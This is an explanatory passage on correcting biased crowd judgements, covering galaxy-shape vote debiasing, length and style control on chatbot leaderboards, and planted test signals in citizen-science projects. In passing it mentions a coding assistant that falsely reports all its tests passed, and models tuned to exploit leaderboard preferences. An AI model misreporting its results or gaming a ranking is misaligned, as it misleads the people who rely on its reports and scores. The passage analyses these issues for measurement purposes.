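$$L=\sqrt{\frac{1}{KGS}\sum_{k,g,s}\left(f_{kgs}-\hat f_{kg}\right)^2}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels (two, spiral and elliptical), $G$ the number of groups and $S$ the number of slices in each group. The share of label $k$ in slice $s$ of group $g$ is $f_{kgs}$, and $\hat f_{kg}$ is its share in the sharpest slice. Suppose a single group has four slices, and volunteers called 60%, 55%, 45% and 30% of the galaxies in them spiral. The spiral shares differ from the sharpest slice's by 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, so $L$ is 0.17. The elliptical shares differ by the same amounts, so including them doesn't change $L$.

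$L$ does not fall to zero even for perfect labels, because small samples differ by chance. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues' largest test of image sharpness had 256 groups, with four slices per group and about 232 galaxies per slice. If half the galaxies were spirals, chance alone would give an $L$ of about 0.04. Catalogues can therefore be compared fairly only with the same number of groups, slices and galaxies. Some of $L$ may also reflect real differences between the slices, because each group covers a small range of sizes. The larger galaxies in a group tend to fall in the sharper slices, and at a given luminosity larger galaxies are more often spirals.

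Cabrera-Vives and colleagues measured the bias in the original Galaxy Zoo's raw and corrected votes, and applied the same measure to catalogues made by experts and by a machine-learning program. When they required only a majority to agree, the corrected votes were less biased than the raw ones. Raising the required level of agreement had no clear effect on the bias in the raw votes, but it increased the bias in the corrected votes. At 80% agreement, the corrected votes had lost much of their advantage.

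This is because the correction shrinks as the vote approaches unanimity. With a factor of 6, an elliptical fraction of 80% falls to 40%, and one of 95% falls to 76%. But 99% falls only to 94%, and 100% doesn't change. Bamford's team had designed the correction assuming that such labels needed no adjustment.

In these groups, a galaxy needs more than 96% of the votes for elliptical to stay above 80% after its vote ratio is divided by 6. A strict cut on the corrected votes therefore removes the doubtful cases, but it keeps both the true ellipticals and the spirals whose arms are so hard to see that almost every volunteer called them elliptical.

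When more than 80% of people report spiral arms, Cabrera-Vives and colleagues consider it almost certain that the galaxy has them, because a blurred elliptical rarely looks like a spiral. But a blurred spiral often looks elliptical, and the blur then misleads everyone in the same way. A correction for this has to lower the elliptical vote share even when it is unanimous, which requires information beyond the votes. Galaxy Zoo: Hubble obtained this information by showing volunteers artificially blurred images of galaxies whose shapes were clear in the originals.

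### Where the assumption fails

Walmsley and colleagues used Hart's method in Galaxy Zoo DECaLS, for redshifts between 0.02 and 0.15. The method removed the trend with distance for most questions but overcorrected two, which asked whether a galaxy is smooth or featured and how large its central bulge is. After the correction, the share of featured galaxies rose with distance instead of falling.

Real change over time is unlikely to explain this, because the method makes every slice match the one nearest Earth whether or not the galaxies have changed. It more likely comes from the coarse slices, which created the same problem for Hart's team.

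Walmsley and colleagues add that the corrected fractions are quite uncertain but come without error bars. They suggest that the right value for a galaxy is often between the raw and corrected fractions. But the corrected fraction is not a strict upper limit, because even the nearest images miss some detail. They strongly advise using corrected votes only for large populations, where some of the errors may cancel out.

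The assumption that distant galaxies resemble nearby ones becomes doubtful at greater distances. Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn, whose volunteers worked alongside the neural network Zoobot, mainly covers redshifts between 0 and 1. Light from a redshift of 1 has travelled for nearly eight billion years, and galaxies have changed a good deal since then. Forcing distant galaxies to match nearby ones would erase those changes along with the bias. About a fifth of the survey's objects also had no redshift, so their votes could not be corrected for distance. Pearson and colleagues therefore published the votes without debiasing.

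The James Webb Space Telescope can see much further. According to *Galaxy Zoo JWST* (2025), up to 75% of disc galaxies at redshifts between 3 and 7 are featureless. Comparison with nearby galaxies can't show how much of this is real, because nobody expects them to have the same mix of shapes. Volunteers were also less likely than experts to report features in the same galaxies, so some galaxies counted as featureless may have features that volunteers missed. *Galaxy Zoo CEERS* (2025), which also uses Webb images, had at least 40 volunteers look at each galaxy and corrected for bias when calculating the share of galaxies with bars, out to a redshift of about 4.

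*Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025) describes another recent catalogue, from the European space telescope Euclid. It reports that 9,976 volunteers classified 114,000 galaxies, most of which were to receive only five votes each. The published figures are the vote fractions Zoobot predicts for each image as it appears. Zoobot can give two apparently smooth galaxies slightly different fractions, so ties at zero should be less common than with five actual votes. But it can't recover spiral arms that have left no trace in the image.

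Astronomers who use these predictions may need to correct them for distance themselves. *Galaxy Spiral Arm Count vs. Concentration and Mass* (2026) does this with a simple form of the no-evolution assumption. The predicted share of two-arm votes is too high at large distances, presumably because additional arms become hard to see. At each redshift, the researchers multiplied the two-arm vote fractions by a factor below 1, chosen so that 65% of spirals were counted as two-armed.

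They applied this correction out to a redshift of 1, which covers a much longer period than the 1.5 billion years for which Bamford's team had defended the assumption. By design, the corrected figures can't show whether two-armed spirals became more or less common over time. The researchers also warn of large uncertainties. The correction reclassified many two-armed galaxies as three-armed, although some of these may really have four or more arms. It moved others into the one-armed class, which grew with distance, possibly for no physical reason.

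After the correction, 30% of spirals at a redshift of 1 have three arms, which agrees well with a separate study of Webb images. This agreement is only modest support for the result, because once the two-armed share is fixed at 65%, the three-armed share can't exceed 35%.

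## Recorded preferences: adjusting for length and style

Public sites that rank AI models correct the votes they already have, much as astronomers correct galaxy votes for distance. The best-known site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for the better one before seeing which models wrote them. If visitors favour long or neatly formatted answers regardless of content, a developer can raise a model's ranking by making it write more.

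### Adding a term for length

The sites use the Bradley–Terry model, except that $r$ is now the score of a whole model and not of a single answer. To adjust for length, they add one term:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(r_A-r_B)+\gamma z]}}.$$

Here $z$ is the difference in length between the two answers, positive when A's is longer, and $\gamma$ is the weight of that difference. The sites estimate $\gamma$ from the votes along with the scores. Suppose $\gamma = 0.4$, the two models are equally good, and A's answer is one unit longer. The chance that A wins is $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 60%. The adjusted ranking uses only the $r$ values, so the two models tie even if A's answers are always one unit longer and win about 60% of the votes.

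To see where $\gamma$ comes from, suppose A and B meet 200 times. In 100 of these comparisons A's answer is one unit longer, and A wins 69%. In the other 100 it is one unit shorter, and A wins 50%. The logarithms of the odds are 0.8 and 0, so

$$(r_A-r_B)+\gamma=0.8,\qquad (r_A-r_B)-\gamma=0,$$

and both $\gamma$ and the difference in scores are 0.4. At equal length, A would win about 60% of the time.

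These equations look like the ones for swapping the order of two answers, but an experimenter decides which answer comes first, whereas the models themselves determined which answer was longer. Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes can't separate a liking that all raters share from real quality. The votes give a definite value for $\gamma$ here because of an extra assumption. Giving each model a single score amounts to assuming that its long answers are as good as its short ones, so any advantage of the long ones must come from style.

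### From AlpacaEval to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's method grew out of AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which GPT-4 judges each model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 favoured long answers, which inflated the win rates of wordy models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) replaced the plain win rate with an estimate of what it would be if every model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

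*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) pointed out that the estimate of a model's result at equal length is reliable only if the model gives at least some long answers and some short ones, which AlpacaEval did not check. If a model always writes twice as much as the baseline, the estimate is a guess. The paper suggested prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers.

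The Chatbot Arena team, then part of the research group LMSYS, applied the idea to human votes in August 2024 and called it style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) lists four features: the length of an answer in tokens, and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature the team took

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A-\text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A+\text{feature}_B}$$

and rescaled it, so that one unit is a typical difference between two answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

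Some models' ranks changed a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, though on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie with it.

In April 2025 Arena also began adjusting for the number of emoji in an answer and for its tone, which an AI model sorted into five levels from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these added adjustments, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

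Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025. Arena's *FAQ* still describes it as part of the ranking, and the code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

Huang's team used the original four features in an experiment of their own. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the results at a conference and online. The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days to improve them before a second round of voting. The weights from both rounds differ a good deal from those that Chatbot Arena published:

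| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The second-round weight for length is almost exactly 0.4, as in the example. But the two rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 usable votes, and the uncertainty ranges for their length weights overlap. Length and formatting are also hard to separate, because long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The weight for lists is therefore a poor measure of how much people like them, though the four weights together may still adjust reasonably for style as a whole.

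### Style or substance

The assumption behind redshift debiasing is at least plausible over moderate distances. But style control assumes that a model's long answers are no better than its short ones, which is false for many requests. A complete answer to a legal question takes more words than an incomplete one, and a list may be the clearest way to present a recipe.

Suppose models A and B differ only in that A includes useful detail that B leaves out. A's answers are one unit longer, and people choose them 60% of the time because they want the detail. Now suppose instead that the extra length is only padding, and people choose A's answers 60% of the time because they look thorough. If $\gamma$ is 0.4, the adjustment produces a tie in both cases. This is right for the padding, but it removes a real advantage when the extra length is useful detail.

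For most models, the reward for length in recorded votes is probably partly a reward for content, since people in experiments seemed to like added information and dislike padding. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, but a length weight of 0.169 would give it only 54% for a one-unit difference. The rest of its advantage must come from formatting, larger differences in length, and better models writing longer answers.

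Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) seems to show a clear case of over-adjustment. Scale AI, which supplies training data, ranks models by votes from users of its chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The company adjusts for length and formatting, and also for loading time because slower answers won more often. It suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of deeper thought.

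Users may be right to prefer slower answers, because some models work through a problem before answering, which takes time and can improve the answer. Scale AI found that this helped on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time therefore removes part of the benefit of thinking. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh with that adjustment alone, and to third with all three adjustments. These users did not seem to mind waiting, though a ranking might reasonably penalise slow models if users did mind.

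This risk grows as a site adjusts for more features. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 127,092 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. It adjusted for formatting and length, and also for readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The full adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, fell by 48.

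Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, had one of the most stable effects. An answer one standard deviation higher in variety had 16.8% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 54 to 46. The figure for bold text was 11.0%. But varied wording may come from a writer with more to say, and there seems little reason for a ranking of chatbots to ignore that.

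Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with other tests of ability and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured it better. The extra features also did little to improve predictions of votes. The fitted model predicted 63.5% of votes correctly with formatting alone and 64.2% with everything included. The large changes in rank are presumably due to many models being so close together that a small adjustment moves one past a dozen others. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems sensible. If a model holds its place in both, its position doesn't depend on whether length and formatting count as quality.

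### Prompts that call for longer answers

The adjustment can also go wrong when nobody cares about length. Suppose A is better than B at mathematics and no better at trivia, and writes more than B on mathematics questions and less on trivia. If A wins 69% of the mathematics comparisons and 50% of the trivia comparisons, the figures are the same as in the first example and $\gamma$ again comes out as 0.4, but here the whole effect comes from the prompts.

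The error spreads to other models because the site uses one $\gamma$ for all of them. If a third model, C, is exactly as good as B but always writes one unit more, it wins half of its comparisons with B, as it should. But the equation $(r_C-r_B)+0.4=0$ puts C's score 0.4 below B's, which implies that C would win only 40% of the time at equal length.

An analyst who suspects this can fit mathematics and trivia separately. But in this example A always writes more on mathematics, so there are no short mathematics answers to compare with the long ones. This is the same problem as in AlpacaEval, and it gets worse as the categories get finer.

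Arena's votes on tone contain a likely example. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which is odd if people like friendliness. The team attributes this to some visitors having asked the chatbot to mock them, so that the harsh answer did what they asked. For those requests, tone is part of the answer's quality, and an adjustment based on average preferences penalises the better answer.

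LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that something the votes do not record, such as step-by-step reasoning, may affect both length and quality, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. In April 2025 the team still described its analysis as observational. In a randomised trial, a site could randomly instruct each model to answer briefly or at length. Every model would then have both kinds of answer to every kind of prompt, which would solve the problem in this section. The trial still couldn't show whether people preferred the longer answers for their length or their content.

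### Developers who adapt to the score

Developers can change their models in response to a published correction, whereas a galaxy's shape stays the same when astronomers publish one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy from April 2026, allows developers to test several versions of an unreleased model under code names, and Arena shares conversation data with them. They can then release whichever version does best.

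Developers can react to the adjustment by looking for features it leaves out. In April 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Arena's statement that Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It fell on the leaderboard when Arena began adjusting for emoji and tone later that month. If features are added one at a time like this, Arena always adjusts for a feature after developers have found it.

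Developers can also exploit the adjustment itself. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the adjustment adds 0.4 to the score of a model that shortens its answers by one unit. If the cut removes useful detail and lowers the model's raw score from the votes by 0.3, its adjusted score still rises by 0.1, although people now like its answers less. The raw score gives developers the opposite incentive, to pad answers.

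In RSI Arena, the agents could respond to the votes. The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained gave very short answers in the first round, with a median of 61 tokens, but the median rose to 508 in the second. The gap between its style-adjusted rating and that of NVIDIA's own chatbot, built on the same base model, narrowed from 207 points to 35. At equal style, that corresponds to winning about 45% of votes against NVIDIA's chatbot, up from about 23%.

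An adjustment that fully removed the effect of length should not reward a model merely for writing more. But 61 tokens is perhaps 45 words, too few to answer many questions properly, so much of the gain may be real. People may also dislike extremely short answers more than a single weight per unit of length allows for. Benchmark results don't settle this, because across the ten chatbots, changes in benchmark scores had no clear relation to changes in human ratings.

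Adjustments made during training can also overcorrect. Ferrara's team compared their method with R-DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that penalises length. R-DPO removed 77% of the extra length that ordinary training had added to the smaller model's answers, and 89% for the larger one. But the trained models then predicted the raters' choices less well on pairs of unequal length than on other pairs, so Ferrara's team concluded that R-DPO had reversed the preference for length. When they used the penalty at its published strength, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% had formatting, compared with 62% after ordinary training, apparently because the reward for length had moved to formatting.

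### What a measure of the bias would need

A measure like the one Cabrera-Vives and colleagues used for galaxy labels would need groups of answers that are equal in true quality, and a feature of their presentation that varies within each group. If $w_{gs}$ is how often the longer answer wins in group $g$ when the difference in length falls in slice $s$, the measure could be

$$L=\sqrt{\frac{1}{GS}\sum_{g,s}\left(w_{gs}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2},$$

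with $G$ groups and $S$ slices in each. Suppose there is one group with four slices, from nearly equal lengths to very different ones, and the longer answer wins 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% of the time. Then $L$ is 0.09. With 100 votes per slice, chance alone would give about 0.05. In one respect this is easier than with galaxies, because no slice has to serve as the reference: two equally good answers should each win half the time.

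It is hard to find answers of equal quality without relying on the judgements being tested. If analysts grouped answers by their ratings, a long mediocre answer would end up with short good ones, which would hide much of the bias.

Some recent work meets part of the requirement. Ferrara's test with signed answers comes close, because adding a first name to the end of a text doesn't change its quality, but the raters were simulated. Wu and Aji used human raters and could compare long and short answers with the same kinds of mistake, but the short ones contained less information. Compar:IA has many real votes, but Zilinskas and colleagues could check them against outside tests only for whole models, and a model's average ability is weak evidence of which of two particular answers was better.

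Mathematics and code may be the best place to start, since a program can check whether two answers both reach the right result or pass the same tests. An analyst could search existing votes for pairs that are equally correct but differ in length. But correctness isn't all that people want, and the longer solution may be better explained. Ferrara and colleagues suggest another way to determine the level of a shared bias, by collecting a small set of judgements from people known to be free of it, though someone would first have to identify those people.

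## Simulation: degraded images and planted signals

People known to be free of a bias are hard to find, but researchers can sometimes make test items with known answers. Astronomers degrade clear pictures of nearby galaxies until the galaxies look distant, or add an artificial signal to real data, such as that of a planet passing in front of a star. Both methods measure what volunteers miss, but only for the kinds of object that the astronomers simulate.

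### Making nearby galaxies look distant

The galaxies in Galaxy Zoo: Hubble have a median redshift of about 0.9. At such distances the team could not assume, as Bamford's team had for the original Galaxy Zoo, that the mix of shapes had stayed the same.

Willett, Galloway and colleagues instead chose 288 galaxies at redshifts below 0.013, close enough for their shapes to be clear in images from the Sloan survey. A program called FERENGI turned each image into a series showing how the galaxy would look to Hubble at redshifts between 0.3 and 1. Galaxies tended to be brighter in the past, but by an uncertain amount, so the program also made versions with different amounts of added light. Volunteers classified the resulting images on the usual website and answered the same questions as for real images.

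For one of these galaxies, 90% of volunteers reported features in the first image of the series but only 22.5% did in the last, where it would have been classified as an elliptical. Every image showed the same galaxy, so the whole drop is classification bias. Comparing each galaxy with itself can separate the effect of distance from real changes in the galaxy population.

### The correction formula

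The team used these series to estimate how people would have voted on a real distant galaxy if it had been at a redshift of 0.3. With $f$ for the fraction who reported features, $z$ for the redshift and $\mu$ for the surface brightness (the light per patch of sky, on a scale where lower numbers are brighter), the correction is

$$f_{\text{corrected}}=1-(1-f)\,e^{-(z-0.3)/\zeta},\qquad \log_{10}\zeta=0.50-0.03\,\mu.$$

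The term $1-f$ is the share of people who did not report features. The formula shrinks that share, and shrinks it more for galaxies that are further away.

For a galaxy at $z=0.8$ with a surface brightness of 20 and a raw fraction of 0.40, the second equation gives $\log_{10}\zeta=-0.10$, so $\zeta$ is 0.79. The exponential is then $e^{-0.5/0.79}$, or 0.53. Multiplying the 60% who did not report features by 0.53 leaves 32%, so the corrected fraction is 0.68. Surface brightness makes little difference. At 22, which is about six times fainter, the corrected fraction would be 0.71.

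The estimate of $\zeta$ is uncertain because only 28 of the 288 galaxies had enough usable images for the team to measure how quickly their votes declined. The line through those 28 results provides the correction for tens of thousands of real galaxies.

### When a vote can be corrected

Earlier corrections left a vote fraction of zero at zero, but this one raises it. If nobody reports features in a galaxy at the example's distance and brightness, the formula changes the fraction from 0 to 0.47. That might be about right for a spiral whose arms have blurred away, but it would be badly wrong for a true elliptical, and the votes for the two are identical.

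The correction therefore works only where degraded and clear votes have a one-to-one relation. If nearly all simulated galaxies with a degraded fraction of 0.40 had clear fractions close to 0.68, a vote of 0.40 could be corrected to about 0.68. If those with a degraded fraction of 0.05 had clear fractions anywhere from 0 to 0.8, no single corrected value would be right for all of them.

To find out where the relation holds, Willett's team sorted the simulated images by redshift and surface brightness. In each group they plotted the fractions from the degraded images against those from the clear ones, using the image at redshift 0.3 as the clear version, and fitted a curve. The flatter the curve, the less of the difference between two galaxies in the clear images remained in the degraded ones. The team required a slope of at least 0.4, so galaxies whose fractions differed by 0.10 in the clear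 images had to differ by at least 0.04 in the degraded ones. They chose this threshold by inspection and testing, and a different team might have chosen another.

| | Simulated images | Real galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable | 1,690 (49%) | 29,527 (26%) |
| Lower limit only | 1,678 (49%) | 9,667 (9%) |
| Too little data | 81 (2%) | 53,555 (47%) |
| Redshift of 0.3 or less, no correction needed | – | 13,815 (12%) |
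| Redshift unknown | – | 7,141 (6%) |
| Total | 3,449 | 113,705 |

The counts in the paper's table imply that 30% of the real galaxies not already known to be at a redshift of 0.3 or less could be corrected, but the paper's text gives 17%.

"Lower limit only" means that the true fraction is probably higher than the raw one by an unknown amount. For these galaxies, the catalogue keeps the raw fraction and adds a range covering the middle 68% of the clear fractions found among similar simulated images. This seems better than a single corrected number, because astronomers can see how much information the blur has destroyed.

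Nearly half of the real galaxies had too few simulated counterparts, compared with 2% of the simulated images. The simulations stop at a redshift of 1, and many of Hubble's galaxies are further away. Others have a combination of brightness and distance that the 288 nearby galaxies could not reproduce.

Keeping only the correctable galaxies creates a new bias. At large distances a galaxy is more likely to be correctable if many people reported features in it, so the corrected sample contains too many galaxies with obvious features. The team advises astronomers to vary the required vote fraction with distance.

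They also corrected only the first question, on whether a galaxy is smooth or has features. Far fewer people reached the later questions. Those deep in the tree, such as the ones about the structure of spiral arms, received about four answers per simulated image on average, but the method needed at least ten.

Researchers could run a similar test with the coding assistant that reports that all its tests have passed. One group of raters could see the report with the test log, and another only the report. If the second group gave true and false reports the same ratings, no formula could distinguish them using those ratings alone.

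### Old galaxies and new ones

The method assumes that distant galaxies fade from view in the same way as nearby ones. This assumption is weaker than the one it replaces, that the mix of shapes never changed. It is plausible for an ordinary spiral, but many galaxies in the early universe were irregular, with several bright clumps and no clear arms. Such galaxies are rare or absent nearby, so a sample of degraded modern galaxies can't show how quickly volunteers stop noticing clumps.

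Willett and colleagues could do little to check the results independently. Experts had classified only nine of the galaxies whose fraction rose from below 0.25 to above 0.50, and they saw some sign of a disk in seven. That is encouraging, but nine galaxies are too few to establish how often such large corrections are right.

The same project also tested volunteers by adding artificial points of light to images of galaxies. Gas falling into a black hole can make the centre of a galaxy shine, and people may mistake the glow for a central bulge of stars. The team altered about a hundred galaxies in each of two sets, making 15 versions of each galaxy by combining three colours with five brightness levels. They mixed these with unaltered images and did not point them out during classification. Astronomers later used the results to identify galaxies that have an active black hole but no bulge.

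### Planted planets

Planet Hunters used planted signals to measure how often its volunteers missed a planet. NASA's Kepler telescope recorded the brightness of more than 150,000 stars every half hour. When a planet passes in front of its star, an event called a transit, it blocks a little of the light. The fraction blocked is roughly

$$\text{depth}=\left(\frac{R_{\text{planet}}}{R_{\text{star}}}\right)^2.$$

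A planet with four times the Earth's radius dims a star like the Sun by about 0.13%. Volunteers looked at one star's light curve at a time, a graph of its measured brightness over 33.5 days, and drew boxes around any dips.

In *Planet Hunters*, Schwamb, Lintott and colleagues (2012) made 6,494 test cases by subtracting from real light curves the light that an imaginary planet would have blocked. They picked the light curves at random, leaving out stars with known planets or a companion star that causes similar dips. The imaginary planets had 2 to 15 times the Earth's radius and orbited in half a day to 15 days, so that at least two transits fell within the 33.5 days. Because the light curves were real, the test cases kept the stars' flickering and the instrument's faults, both of which can hide a transit.

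A planted planet counted as recovered only if it survived the project's full selection process. Volunteers with more than half of the total weight had to mark a transit, and a smaller group then had to confirm that there were at least two. The team could also check how many of Kepler's own planet candidates passed the same process. Adding up their counts gives these totals:

| Planet radius (Earth = 1) | Planted planets recovered | Kepler candidates recovered |
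|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 729 of 1,799 (41%) | 29 of 144 (20%) |
| 3 to 4 | 896 of 1,198 (75%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| 4 to 15 | 3,071 of 3,497 (88%) | 108 of 139 (78%) |

Schwamb and colleagues summarise the detection rates for planted planets as 40% at two to three Earth radii, 75% at three to four and at least 85% above that. The number of transits made no difference, as people were just as likely to find a planet that crossed its star twice as one that crossed it 18 times.

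### From a detection rate to a count

A detection rate can correct a count for the objects that volunteers missed. If they find $N$ planets of a certain kind and detect a share $p$ of those that exist, the best estimate of the true number is

$$\frac{N}{p}.$$

Suppose volunteers find 30 planets with two to three times the Earth's radius. If they detect 40% of such planets, as they did with the planted ones, the data should contain about 75. Using the 20% rate from real candidates instead doubles the estimate to about 150.

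The two rates differ because the planted planets were spread evenly between two and three Earth radii, while the real ones were mostly near the lower end and caused shallower dips. When the team compared dips of the same depth, the recovery rates for planted and real planets were statistically consistent.

Depth is therefore a better basis for the correction than a planet's size. A planet of four Earth radii in front of a star twice as wide as the Sun produces the same faint dip as a planet of two Earth radii in front of the Sun. A more careful calculation would use the detection rate at each planet's own depth, so a planet found where the rate is 80% would count as 1.25 planets, and one found where it is 25% would count as four. The correction becomes useless where the rate is close to zero, as Schwamb and colleagues expect for Earth-sized planets, because there are almost no detections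 to multiply.

For planets above four Earth radii, Schwamb's team judged that the two rates agreed. Each size group contained few real candidates, so large differences could arise by chance. But when these groups are combined, the rates differ by ten percentage points, more than three standard errors. Different stars and depths may again explain the gap, though the team tested that explanation only for the smallest planets.

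The team used the rates to check whether Kepler's list was complete, not to correct a planet count. Software and the mission's scientists had compiled the list. Volunteers had found seven candidates missing from its first version, and an improved version of the software later found all seven. If ten large planets had still been missing, volunteers should have found eight or nine of them, but they found none. Schwamb and colleagues concluded that the list of large planets on short orbits was nearly complete. The argument is good as long as volunteers can see the planets that the software misses. If both tend to miss planets around the same stars, such as those that flicker a lot, the average detection rate overstates how often volunteers would find the planets missing from the list.

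### Who saw the simulations, and when

The team added simulations with planted planets after May 2011, when volunteers had already classified most of the real light curves from this period. The website had changed by then, and 34% of the people who classified a simulation had never seen a real light curve from the set under study. Only logged-in volunteers saw simulations. Ideally, the same volunteers would have seen both the simulations and the real curves during the same weeks.

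Volunteers may also have been able to recognise the simulations. By then, most other curves on the site came from Kepler's next observing period and had gaps where data were missing, while the simulations, made from the earlier data, mostly had none. An experienced volunteer could have guessed that a curve without gaps might be a test and looked at it more carefully, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

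Schwamb and colleagues think this had little effect, for two reasons. Only 13% of the people who classified a simulation saw more than ten, so few had a chance to notice the pattern. And some of the remaining real curves from the earlier period were still appearing alongside the simulations, so a curve without gaps was not necessarily a test. They also checked 154 real candidates that volunteers had finished classifying before the website changed, and found a similar recovery rate. That check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on guesses about what volunteers noticed.

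The planted transits were also simpler than real ones. Every simulated planet followed a circular orbit and crossed the middle of its star. A real planet may cross near the edge, which makes the dip shorter and easier to miss.

Planet Hunters also used the simulations to give better volunteers more weight. Marking the planted transits raised a person's weight, and missing them all lowered it by 0.2 times the share of people who had spotted at least one. If 90% of the others saw a transit, missing it lowered the weight by 0.18, and if nobody saw it, the weight stayed the same. This is fair to volunteers, but it means that the weights don't show when everyone has missed a planet. Only about a quarter of registered volunteers saw any simulations, typically just two, so most weights still depended on agreement with the majority.

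### Planted gravitational lenses

Space Warps made planted signals central to its analysis. Its volunteers look for gravitational lenses, massive galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or several images. The first search covered about 430,000 images from a telescope in Hawaii, of which perhaps one in 5,000 contained a lens. Marshall, Verma and colleagues (2015) report in *Space Warps* that around 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months.

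The team mixed training images into the stream. Some were real pictures with a simulated lens added, and others were real pictures in which experts had found no lens. Training images made up two in five of the images at first, and the share fell in steps to one in ten as a volunteer gained experience. After voting on a training image, the volunteer saw immediately whether the answer was right. To get credit for a simulated lens, they had to click on its arcs.

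Frequent simulations could lead people to expect lenses to be common. The website therefore showed how often simulations were appearing and displayed messages reminding people that real lenses are rare.

For each volunteer, the software keeps an error table with two numbers, the share of simulated lenses they spotted and the share of empty images they correctly passed over. The Dawid–Skene method has to estimate such tables from other people's votes, but here they come from images with known answers. After every vote on an ordinary image, the software updates the odds that it contains a lens:

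$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{lens})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{no lens})}.$$

For example, a volunteer might spot 80% of simulated lenses and correctly mark nothing on 90% of empty images. A new image starts with a 0.0002 probability of containing a lens. If the volunteer marks a lens, the odds are multiplied by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and the probability rises to about 0.0016. If they mark nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and the probability falls to about 0.00004.

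Lenses are so rare that one good volunteer's vote for a lens still leaves it very unlikely. If six such volunteers mark a lens, the probability reaches 98%, above the 95% the project required for a candidate. If all six mark nothing, it falls below one in ten million, and the image leaves the queue. A newcomer starts at 50% for both accuracy rates, so their votes multiply the odds by 1 and have no effect until their answers on training images show how accurate they are. Even someone who is always wrong is useful, because the software learns to count their answers as evidence for the opposite.

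Using individual tables, the project recovered around 90% of simulated lenses with few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues gave everyone the same fixed table instead, recovery stayed below 80% in the first round and below 60% in the second, which used harder images.

### A blind spot shared by everyone

The method assumes that a volunteer's chance of spotting a lens doesn't depend on the kind of lens. Suppose that all the simulated lenses have blue arcs, and that every volunteer spots 80% of these and wrongly marks 10% of empty images. Suppose also that some real lenses have red arcs, and that volunteers mark only 10% of them, the same rate as for empty images.

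People then respond to a red lens as they would to an empty picture, so their votes contain no information and the probability of a lens should stay at 0.0002. But the software uses the 80% detection rate it measured on blue arcs, so it treats each failure to mark a lens as strong evidence that there is none. There is a 53% chance that the first six volunteers all mark nothing, which is enough to remove the image. A single vote for a lens would delay its removal by only two votes.

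The problem would not show up in the project's own statistics. Every volunteer would appear skilled, and the recovery rate for simulated lenses would be high. Similarly, raters tested only on arithmetic slips planted in AI answers might look reliable while missing invented quotations.

Adding a few red arcs to the training images would help little. If a tenth of the simulated lenses were red, each volunteer's measured success rate would fall from 80% to 73%. Using that single rate for all lenses, the software would still reject nearly every red one. The team would have to calculate the recovery rate for red lenses separately to discover the blind spot, and the software would have to treat red lenses as a separate possibility to avoid rejecting them. Marshall and colleagues suggest that future versions could use error tables that vary with a lens's type, colour or brightness. They had already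 found that recovery differed by type, with lensed quasars the easiest to spot and lensed galaxies the hardest.

Volunteers trained mainly on lenses with blue and green arcs found a real lens with a red arc, so people can recognise lenses that differ from their training images. But we can't tell from one success how many similar lenses they missed.

The images without lenses can have the same weakness. For the first round, experts left out anything that resembled a lens, such as colliding galaxies and some spiral arms. Volunteers could therefore do well on the training images and still mistake a spiral arm for an arc. The second round corrected this by using false alarms from the first round as training images.

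### Simulated lenses and real ones

*SPACE WARPS* (More, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team made the simulated lenses. They started with real galaxies in the survey and estimated each one's mass from its brightness and distance. They then placed an imaginary galaxy or quasar behind each one, calculated how the nearer galaxy's gravity would bend the light, and added the resulting arcs to the real picture with suitable blur and noise.

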